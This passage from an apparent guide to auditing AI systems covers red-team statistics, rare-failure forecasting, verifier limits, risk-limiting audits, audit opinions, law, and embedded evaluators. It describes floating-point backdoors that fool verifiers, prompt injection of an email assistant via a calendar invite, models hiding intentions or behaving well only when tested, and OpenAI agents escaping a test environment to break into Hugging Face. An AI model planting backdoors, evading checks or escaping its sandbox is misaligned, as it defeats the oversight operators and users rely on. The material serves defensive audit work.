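It is easy to overstate how many attacks took place. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign. To count as a second, another campaign must start afresh, with a different person or random starting point and no shared information. With so few trials, 3/n is too rough, and the auditor should solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 exactly:

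| Independent campaigns, all failed | Highest success rate for similar campaigns, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |

One failed attack campaign is by itself very weak evidence of whether the next team will succeed. It becomes persuasive mainly when the auditor also knows that the team that ran it usually breaks weak systems.

### Forecasting rare failures

Even without a skilled attacker, a deployed system can receive worse inputs than any in the test because it handles so many. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how bad the worst ones will be. The method starts from the observation that a prompt the model usually refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer.

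1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability that the model gives the harmful answer.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve that describes how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.
4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected in use.

The curve gives the highest probability as 10⁻ᵏ, where every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the harmful answer (k = 6) and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (k = 4). The factor is then two thirds. The forecast for the worst prompt in 10,000 is k = 2.67, or about 1 in 460, and for the worst in 100,000 it is k = 1.78, or about 1 in 60. An auditor who collected only one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no failures.

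Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. Underestimates are the more dangerous error in an audit, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

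A factor of ten is a wide margin. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method extends the rule of three to larger numbers of uses but still depends on future prompts resembling the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. They forecast at most about a thousandfold increase in the number of uses, while a popular chatbot may handle billions of requests.

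*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) estimates, for each prompt, how many answers a model can give before one is unsafe. It aims for a lower limit on this number that holds for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. An operator could use low estimates to decide which prompts need stronger checks.

### How much access, data and compute an audit needs

A clean test means little if the auditor lacked the resources to find a problem. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what different resources contribute by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model each network could see, how many queries it got, and its size, which stood in for computing power.

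The most useful resource depended on the task. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while more access to the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between average outputs, and the auditor can already see the outputs.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditing networks by how often they ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. Networks that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, no matter how many queries or how much computing power they had. If such an auditor finds no manipulation, that isn't evidence that the developer is honest. To detect this manipulation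 without canary queries, the auditor needs access to the model's raw scores or internal activations.

The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Here the networks' average scores were:

| What the auditing network could see | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities, but no internal activations | not reported here | 0.90 |
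| One layer of internal activations as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |

In the study, the extra conversations raised the score by about 0.17 when the network saw no internal activations, which implies a score of roughly 0.73 for the first cell. One layer of activations and 100 conversations therefore did slightly better than 3,000 conversations without activations. Further layers added almost nothing on average. An operator who refuses to reveal a model's internals could offer more data instead, but on average the extra data did not fully make up for the missing access.

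The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these lies, and extra training data often made that score slightly worse. An auditor whose detector finds no lies should therefore say which kinds the detector was trained on.

These exchange rates are only a rough guide to planning an audit, because the first two tasks used very small models and a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

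### The strongest sentence for each kind of evidence

The figures in the table come from the examples above.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| One confirmed failure | "The system can fail in this way." |
| 10,000 independent clean tests, drawn at random from ordinary use | "With 95% confidence, the system fails in fewer than 3 in 10,000 uses like those we sampled." |
| The same number of clean tests, from templates of 25 similar prompts | "With 95% confidence, the failure rate on prompts of this kind is below roughly 1 in 1,000." |
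| A clean test of every input in a small set | "No input in this set makes the system fail." |
| A billion clean random tests for a secret 64-bit trigger | "Failures on random inputs are extremely rare. We cannot say whether there is a secret trigger." |
| One failed campaign by a team that usually breaks weak systems | "This team did not break the system in 200 hours with the access described, although it broke nine in ten systems known to be weak." |
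| Ten independent failed campaigns | "With 95% confidence, a similar campaign has at most a 26% chance of success." |
| A forecast from 1,000 prompts | "If use stays the same, we expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to succeed about 1 time in 60, but this could be wrong by a factor of ten or more." |
| A lie detector that found nothing | "We found no lies of the kinds our detector was trained to recognise, and it misses some of those." |

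## Using proofs and outcome checks

When there are too many possible inputs to test, a mathematical proof can sometimes cover a huge number of them at once. When no proof is feasible, people may still be able to check the system's results instead of trusting the system.

### What a verifier proves

Researchers most often try to prove that a model is robust around one particular input. Let f(x) be the label the model gives to an input x. The model is robust at x, within distance e, if

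f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance e of x

This rules out adversarial examples that close to x. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such properties and returns "proven", "refuted" or "unknown". It is sound if every property it labels "proven" is true, and complete if it proves every true property.

A verifier can be sound by always answering "unknown" or complete by always answering "proven", so neither soundness nor completeness is useful alone. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that an ordinary search for attacks also counts as a complete verifier if it declares a model robust whenever it finds no attack. An auditor needs soundness more, because an unsound verifier may approve a model that fails, whereas an incomplete one only gives extra "unknown" answers.

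### Bounding a small network by hand

Many verifiers use bound propagation, which works out the range of values that each unit of a network can take, one layer at a time. Suppose a lender's network has two inputs, a and b, two hidden units and one output unit:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a − b)

score = h₁ − h₂

The lender approves anyone with a score above zero. An applicant with a = 3 and b = 1 has h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 2, so the score is 2 and the applicant gets the loan. The table shows the ranges if someone can change each input by up to 0.4 or 0.6.

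| | Changes of up to 0.4 | Changes of up to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2.6 to 3.4 | 2.4 to 3.6 |
| b | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| h₁ | 3.2 to 4.8 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| h₂ | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| score | 0.4 to 3.6 | −0.4 to 4.4 |

For changes of up to 0.4, the score can't fall below 0.4, so a few additions are enough to prove that the applicant always gets the loan. For changes of up to 0.6, the verifier's range includes negative scores, so it returns "unknown".

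The decision is safe in both cases. Both hidden units stay above zero, so the score is (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is at least 0.8. The range in the table is too wide because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs a = 2.4, with the highest h₂, which needs a = 3.6, and no applicant can have both values of a.

A verifier can avoid this by passing formulas such as a + b through the network instead of ranges. It can also cut the ranges of a and b in half and examine the four combinations separately. The lowest score across the four is then 0.2, which completes the proof. This splitting, called branch and bound, can make a verifier complete, but each further split may double the number of cases.

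### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly contest between verifiers. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound. The table shows how many properties α,β-CROWN proved or refuted in five of the tasks.

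| Task | Parameters in the network | Properties settled |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Images, with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Images, with conventional networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Images, with the VGGNet16 network | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

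VGGNet16 was the largest network in the contest, but some of the 18 properties allowed changes to only one pixel, so the result is less impressive than the network's size suggests. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations, and the contest's versions had only two or three layers. An auditor therefore can't expect these tools to verify a large chatbot.

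The aircraft task is close to ideal for verification because the network has only five inputs and the properties being verified cover whole regions of possible flight situations. An image certificate covers only images close to one picture. An auditor who certifies 10,000 test pictures has proven nothing about the next picture a customer uploads, so the operator would have to run the verifier on each new picture.

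Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One network in the competition report, trained with verification in mind, labelled 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of them against changes of up to 2 steps on the 255-step colour scale. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier certified 35.5%.

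### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty to handle larger models. Like Goldwasser and colleagues' procedure against backdoors, it runs the model on many noisy copies of an input, but returns the most common label instead of an average.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the most common label can't change within the radius

R = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and p, which must be above one half, is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, so a share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

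The formula comes from the worst arrangement of labels, in which a flat boundary divides the inputs that get the top label from all the others. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the top label's side, the original input is 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary. An attacker who moves the input that far puts half of the copies on the wrong side, so the most common label may change. Cohen and colleagues showed that no other arrangement lets the attacker succeed with a smaller change.

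The auditor estimates p by sampling. By the rule of three, if 300 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, a certificate could rest on a wrong bound for p up to 5% of the time, so an operator who issues millions of certificates should use a much higher confidence level and more copies.

R is a straight-line distance. In an image of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers turning one pixel from black to white (a distance of 1) but not two (1.41). It also covers changing every pixel by about 0.04. More noise can reduce R, because the model makes more mistakes on noisier copies. If doubling s to 1 reduces p to 0.8, R falls to 0.84.

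Smoothing only requires querying the model, so it works on models too large for a verifier to analyse. But the guarantee applies to the vote among noisy copies of the input. If the operator runs the model only once per customer to save money, the guarantee does not apply to the answer the customer gets.

### What a certificate leaves out

A robustness certificate does not cover input changes larger than its bound, e. An attacker who can wear a hat in front of a face scanner is not limited to faint changes in each pixel.

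Distance is also a poor measure of meaning. Replacing "now" with "not" changes one letter and can reverse an instruction, while a complete rewording may mean the same as the original. To try to deal with this, the designers of the competition's sentence task produced rewordings of sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. They used a language model to convert each rewording into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier then had to show that a small network gives the same label everywhere in the box. The label varied within 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Even where it doesn't vary, an attacker may find a rewording that falls outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model.

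The property may also be the wrong one. A model that approves every loan is robust, since no change to an application alters the result. An auditor should read the exact property before looking at how many inputs passed.

### When the deployed network computes something else

Verifiers usually analyse a network as if it ran in exact arithmetic, but computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier can therefore be sound for the mathematical network but not for the deployed one.

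Their simplest example uses the number 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion. In the common 64-bit format, the next number the computer can store after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so adding 1 can have no effect:

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

The only difference is the order in which a network adds up long lists of numbers. That order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

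Szász and colleagues used this to plant backdoors that are triggered by the computer running the network instead of by the input. They added a few units to a network that reads handwritten digits. These units calculate sums like the ones above and switch the network to wrong answers if the result shows that the computer added the numbers in a particular order or used a particular number format. On a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, one of the altered networks was right 98.11% of the time when it processed ten pictures at once, and 0.11% of the time when it processed them one by one.

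They then gave four kinds of altered network to eight well-known verifiers:

| What triggers the planted behaviour | Verifiers that noticed it |
|---|---|
| A different number format (32-bit or 64-bit) | 0 of 8 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 8 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 |

MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN missed the harder version. DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono detected it, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck. The 2026 competition winner also uses the techniques behind β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. The hardest version is the least worrying in practice, because it did not activate in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried. The format trigger is more serious, since operators often switch between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

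Rounding errors can also defeat a verifier when nobody has tampered with the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened pictures until MIPVerify could barely certify them. They then made tiny random changes within the certified distance until rounding errors changed the running network's answer.

### How much the rounding gap matters

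Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, suggests that whether this is a practical danger depends mainly on who supplied the weights.

Murray studied a quick certificate based on a limit, L, on how fast a model's scores can change as its input changes. If the top label's score leads every other label's by more than L × e, no input change of size e can change the top label. This method has been scaled up to models with a billion parameters, but it tends to underestimate their robustness. That underestimate might leave enough room for rounding errors.

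Murray searched for test pictures with false certificates on three honestly trained image networks, at the distances people normally use, and found none. False certificates did exist for specially constructed pictures, but only for changes of about two millionths or less.

Murray then acted as a malicious supplier. He added a million to the value of every unit in one layer of a digit-reading network and subtracted the effect in the next layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but floating-point arithmetic loses small values when adding them to much larger ones. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a certifier whose code had been formally verified still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered network that classifies colour photographs, at least 370 certificates were false.

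An auditor who trusts the supplier can treat rounding as a minor caveat if the inputs and distances are ordinary. If the supplier might be dishonest, the auditor needs a verifier that accounts for the deployed network's arithmetic.

Murray built a certificate checker for standard floating-point arithmetic. It rejected all the false certificates he had found and took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. The share of test inputs that were both correct and certified fell from 95.40% to 95.31% for the honest digit network, but from 35.95% to 27.52% for the one that classifies photographs. The checker doesn't cover some of the shortcuts that fast processors use.

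Another option is to verify the program code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks that never decreases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A proof about the code would account for these decreases. According to Murray, however, the largest network in that study's benchmark has 170,000 parameters, and the tools solved few of the problems.

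Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising alternative. It stores every number as a whole multiple of the same small unit. Numbers stored this way add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total isn't too large to store, and a verifier can firmly limit the rounding error from multiplication. Jia and Rinard similarly recommend quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers. The operator must then deploy the same fixed-point network that the auditor verified.

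If the operator keeps floating-point arithmetic, it can fix the processor, library, number format and order of operations so that the verifier can follow the same steps. Attestation could help show that the operator used the agreed software. These requirements are demanding for a company that rents computers from several suppliers, and Szász and colleagues do not offer a working verifier of this kind.

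### Software independence

Election officials have faced a similar problem for longer. They can't prove that every voting machine runs correct software, and foreign governments are among those with a motive to tamper. To address this, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of NIST proposed in 2006 that voting systems be "software independent", meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable error in the election's outcome.

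A voting machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, because if its software moves votes from one candidate to another, no other record can reveal the error. A scanner that counts paper ballots passes, because people can count the same ballots by hand. Rivest and Wack also defined a stronger version, in which officials can correct the outcome without holding the election again. Well-kept paper ballots usually allow this too.

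Paper ballots make an error detectable, but somebody still has to check them, and counting every ballot by hand is slow. The statistician Philip Stark introduced risk-limiting audits, which usually need only a small random sample of ballots. These audits limit the chance that officials will confirm a wrong winner, for example to 5%. If the sample isn't convincing, officials keep drawing ballots, up to a full hand count.

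Suppose the machines report that Lee beat Khan by 60% to 40%. Officials start with the number 1 and draw paper ballots at random, putting each one back. They multiply the number by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for each Lee ballot and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for each Khan ballot, and confirm the result if the number reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If 90 of the first 150 ballots are for Lee, they have

1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5

and can stop.

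This works like a series of bets on Lee, starting with £1. If Lee did not really win, at most half the ballots are for Lee, and the bets are at best fair, because the average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, so a wrong result passes at most 5% of the time. This limit holds whatever made the machines wrong, even a backdoor that no one could have found by inspecting them.

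Close elections need much larger samples. If Lee had reportedly won by 51% to 49%, officials would typically need about 15,000 ballots. The method also depends on the paper ballots matching what voters chose. If someone has swapped the ballots, or if a machine printed the wrong name and the voter didn't notice, the audit will confirm the wrong result.

### Which AI outputs people can check

Some AI outputs contain everything needed to verify them. If a model factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers, and the check works even if the model has a backdoor.

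In a larger example, Murray used AI models to help write the formal proofs behind his paper's certifier, and a proof-checking program called Rocq confirmed each step. He didn't need to trust the models' reasoning, but he had to read the definitions, assumptions and main theorems himself, because Rocq doesn't check whether they express what he meant. The certifier program he used in the experiments is separate and has no such proof.

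In the verification competition, refutations are easier to check than proofs. A verifier that claims to have refuted a property must supply an input that breaks it, and the organisers run the network on that input. Verifiers supply no comparable evidence for a claimed proof, so the organisers accept it unless another verifier finds an input that breaks the property.

One entrant, ACT, claimed to have proven all 200 vision transformer properties, compared with the winner's 123. It received full marks, but it had given ten wrong answers in other tasks, and the designers of the vision transformer task had already removed most of the pictures that were easy to attack. The scores alone can't show whether ACT did better or made mistakes. Eight of the 13 verifiers, including the winner, had at least one answer marked wrong or missing a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer. The organisers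 hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an auditor should run a second, unrelated verifier and try to attack the inputs that both have certified.

Most uses of AI allow at best a partial check:

| Use | Cheap check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing up a school timetable | Look for clashes | Whether a better timetable exists |
| Copying figures from paper forms | Compare a random sample with the forms | Rare errors outside the sample |
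| Writing software | Run tests | Faults or backdoors that the tests miss |
| Deciding on loans | Check fixed rules, such as the minimum age | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Ranking a news feed | Look for posts that break a stated rule | Whether the ranking serves readers |

Copying figures from forms is the task most like counting votes. The original forms correspond to the ballots, and the auditor can check a total with a similar sampling method. The operator should commit to its figures before the auditor draws the sample.

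Loan decisions are much harder to check. A lender learns whether its customers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. If a manipulated model refuses good applicants, the repayment records won't show it. News feeds have no right answer, so checking individual outputs can't replace an audit of the system.

The check must also be independent of the system. If a second language model reviews the first one's answers, an attacker may be able to fool both with the same text. The checker should preferably be a short program that people can read in full, or a person with access to the original evidence.

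When a system acts on its own, the timing of a check matters. If an email assistant sends a customer's files to a stranger, discovering it the next day doesn't undo the leak. A simple program between the assistant and the mail server could hold any message to an address the user has not approved. This would work however an attacker had manipulated the assistant, as long as the assistant had no other way to send data out and couldn't edit the list of approved addresses.

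## Writing the audit opinion and keeping it current

Most people who rely on an audit read only its conclusion, which auditors call the opinion. Even after testing a system carefully, an auditor can mislead these readers with one imprecise sentence in the opinion.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors in other fields give opinions of two main strengths. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, though never zero, and then states the conclusion positively, such as "In our opinion, the lender applied its published criteria in all material respects." Limited assurance takes less work and leaves a higher risk of error, so the auditor states the conclusion negatively, such as "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the lender did not apply its published criteria."

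A statement that the audit found no failures is only as reliable as the search behind it. An auditor who checked 200 loan decisions and one who checked 20,000 might both write it, so the report needs to describe the search.

Either kind of opinion needs usable criteria. As Lam and colleagues note, ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of things other than accounts, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A vague promise such as "the system is safe" does not meet these requirements.

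Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence have to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same, and to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) extend the same idea to frontier AI. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Typical audit | A conclusion it could support | What it can miss | Cost |
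|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of queries, with some internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with grey-box access, internal records and interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
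| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

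Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They admit that some other industries would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value.

The levels measure confidence and not quality. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

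### Rewriting an overstated opinion

An auditor who has attacked the email assistant from the earlier test plan might write, "The system operates as described." A customer could take this to mean that nobody can make the assistant leak files, now or next year, because the sentence omits seven things.

| Missing item | What a reader might wrongly assume |
|---|---|
| Version | The auditor tested the version now in use |
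| Claims | "As described" covers everything on the operator's website |
| Access | The auditor saw the whole system |
| Adversary | The system withstands anyone |
| Effort | The auditor tried as hard as a real attacker would |
| Exclusions | The auditor looked for every kind of fault |
| Expiry | The conclusion is permanent |

An opinion that supplies them might read as follows, with invented details:

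> From 1 to 26 March 2027 we examined the operator's claim that the assistant never sends information to an address the user has not approved. We considered an attacker who can email the user and has read about the defence. We could read the defence's design and see its detector's scores, but we did not have the language model's weights. Two attacks succeeded against version 4.1, after 31 and 74 hours of expert work. The operator then released version 4.2. We spent another 80 hours and 120,000 automated queries on new attacks against version 4.2, with the settings listed in the appendix, and none succeeded. This does not prove that the claim is true of every email. We did not look for planted backdoors or consider attackers who work for the operator. On 26 March we compared replies from 50 ordinary accounts with those from our copy and found no difference beyond normal variation. This opinion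 expires on 30 September 2027, or earlier if the operator changes the model, the system prompt, the detector or the tools the assistant can use.

The testers worked for 200 hours but spent only 80 of them on the current version, 4.2. An opinion that reported 200 hours of testing and no successful attacks on version 4.2 would be literally true but quite misleading.

If the operator wants a sentence for its website, the auditor could offer this: "In 80 hours, the auditors could not make version 4.2 leak information, though they had succeeded twice with the previous version." The operator may well object to the second half. Brundage and colleagues think companies should be able to correct factual errors in a draft and have their objections recorded, but should not unduly influence the conclusions.

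### Judging someone else's opinion

A reader can look for the same seven items in a published report. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described its access well in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The report lists what OpenAI provided, including the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. It also discloses that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Readers should therefore give less weight to the absence of a criticism than they would if METR could publish freely.

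Auditors can have very little time for an evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra before its release and got four. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the time limits and the narrower scope under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. AEF-1's guidance is that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

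Readers can also overlook the limits of a carefully worded claim. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises the group's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo "did not find evidence" that the model poses "substantially higher risk" of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. This claim is sensible, but it won't reassure anyone who thought the earlier models were too risky, and "substantially" allows for a modest increase in risk.

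### When to reopen an audit

An opinion can become outdated because the system has changed or because attackers have learned something new.

| Event | What the auditor should check again |
|---|---|
| A new model version, including a compressed one | All behavioural claims, with new attacks as well as the old ones |
| Changed settings, such as the system prompt or a filter's threshold | Every claim that depends on those settings |
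| A new source of training data | Accuracy, and signs of poisoned examples |
| A new source of live data, such as web search | Indirect prompt injection |
| New tools or permissions | The worst thing an attacker could now make the system do |
| A reported attack | Whether it works on the audited version, and whether the threat model covers it |
| A new attack method published elsewhere | Whether the original tests were too weak |

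The AI Security Institute also recommends retesting when an operator increases how much text a model can handle at once or lets customers fine-tune the model.

Not every change needs a full audit, and Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on which changes are large enough to need one. The auditor and operator should therefore agree on thresholds in advance. They should compare each new version with the audited one, rather than with the previous version, because small changes add up. If the operator may change 1% of answers per update without telling the auditor, 20 updates could change up to 20% of them.

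How often to check something depends on how fast it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring settings and live behaviour continuously. For the email assistant, a program could compare the settings with the audited ones every night. It could also replay the known attacks every week, though this would only show whether an old fault had returned.

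When someone reports an attack, the auditor should first try to reproduce it. Suppose a researcher makes version 4.2 leak a file by hiding instructions in a calendar invitation sent by email. That attack falls within the sample opinion's threat model, so the auditor should withdraw the conclusion about leaks at once and tell the opinion's readers. If the attack had required a bribed employee, the opinion would stand, though the operator might want a wider audit next time.

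### What the law asks for

Four laws illustrate how differently legislators have treated conformity and attacks.

| Rule | Conformity | Behaviour under attack | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Yes | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yes | Partly, through the platform's own risk assessment | Already in force |
| New York City Local Law 144 | No | No | Already in force |
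| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Only as far as the developer's framework covers it | January 2028 for audits |

Article 15 of the AI Act addresses attacks most directly. It requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered components and adversarial examples. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which gives an auditor a published claim to check.

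But the Article sets no threshold for resistance to attack, and the providers of many high-risk systems assess conformity themselves. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires an outside auditor to give a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion on whether the platform met its obligations. The platform must publish the main parameters of its recommendation system, so conformity is part of the audit. It must also assess systemic risks, including how deliberate manipulation or automated misuse of the service affects them. The auditor therefore has to check whether a social network considered blocking campaigns, but the Article does not require the auditor to stage one.

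New York's hiring law requires the auditor to compare selection rates between groups. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require the auditor to check whether an applicant could reach the top of the list by hiding instructions in a CV.

Illinois SB 315 comes closest to requiring an audit of conformity. According to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law's main duties fall on developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models that evade human oversight. Every year, an independent auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, assesses its internal controls and reports material deviations. Within 30 days, the developer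 must publish a summary and a redacted report, and give the audit report to the state.

Shortly before the governor signed the bill, another law firm, Akerman, described the audit's purpose as checking whether developers adhere to their stated protocols. If a developer's framework includes a promise of 200 hours of expert attacks before each release, the auditor can check that they took place. A promise of only "appropriate testing" leaves much less to check, though the law does prescribe the topics a framework must cover.

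### Evaluators inside the companies

NPR quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, as saying that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. In September 2026, some companies offered more notice.

Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

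One reason to involve outsiders earlier is that some models may behave well only when tested, a worry Apollo Research (2026) shares with others. Training records may show which behaviour the developer rewarded, and an earlier version of the model may not yet have learned to hide its intentions. Another reason is that harm can occur before release. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that some evaluators think checks at the end of development miss behaviour that appears in training or internal use. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

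Apollo Research accepts that developers know their own training runs far better than any outsider could, but argues that outsiders can specialise in scheming and apply what they learn to several developers. An outsider could also review sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. The benefit of specialisation depends on several companies allowing such reviews, so one company's pilot can't provide it.

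On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
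| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Analysing models' internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's assignment includes four claims that evidence could refute. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single log entry could disprove that claim, but supporting it would require fairly complete logs and a reliable way to search them.

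ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. This is far more than most evaluators have had, but it is less than employee-like access because they can't read OpenAI's internal chat. thezvi points out that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check would be the most conventional kind of conformity audit. He quotes former OpenAI safety researchers who think the company has retreated from Altman's pledge.

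Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects mainly to OpenAI's control. The company chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

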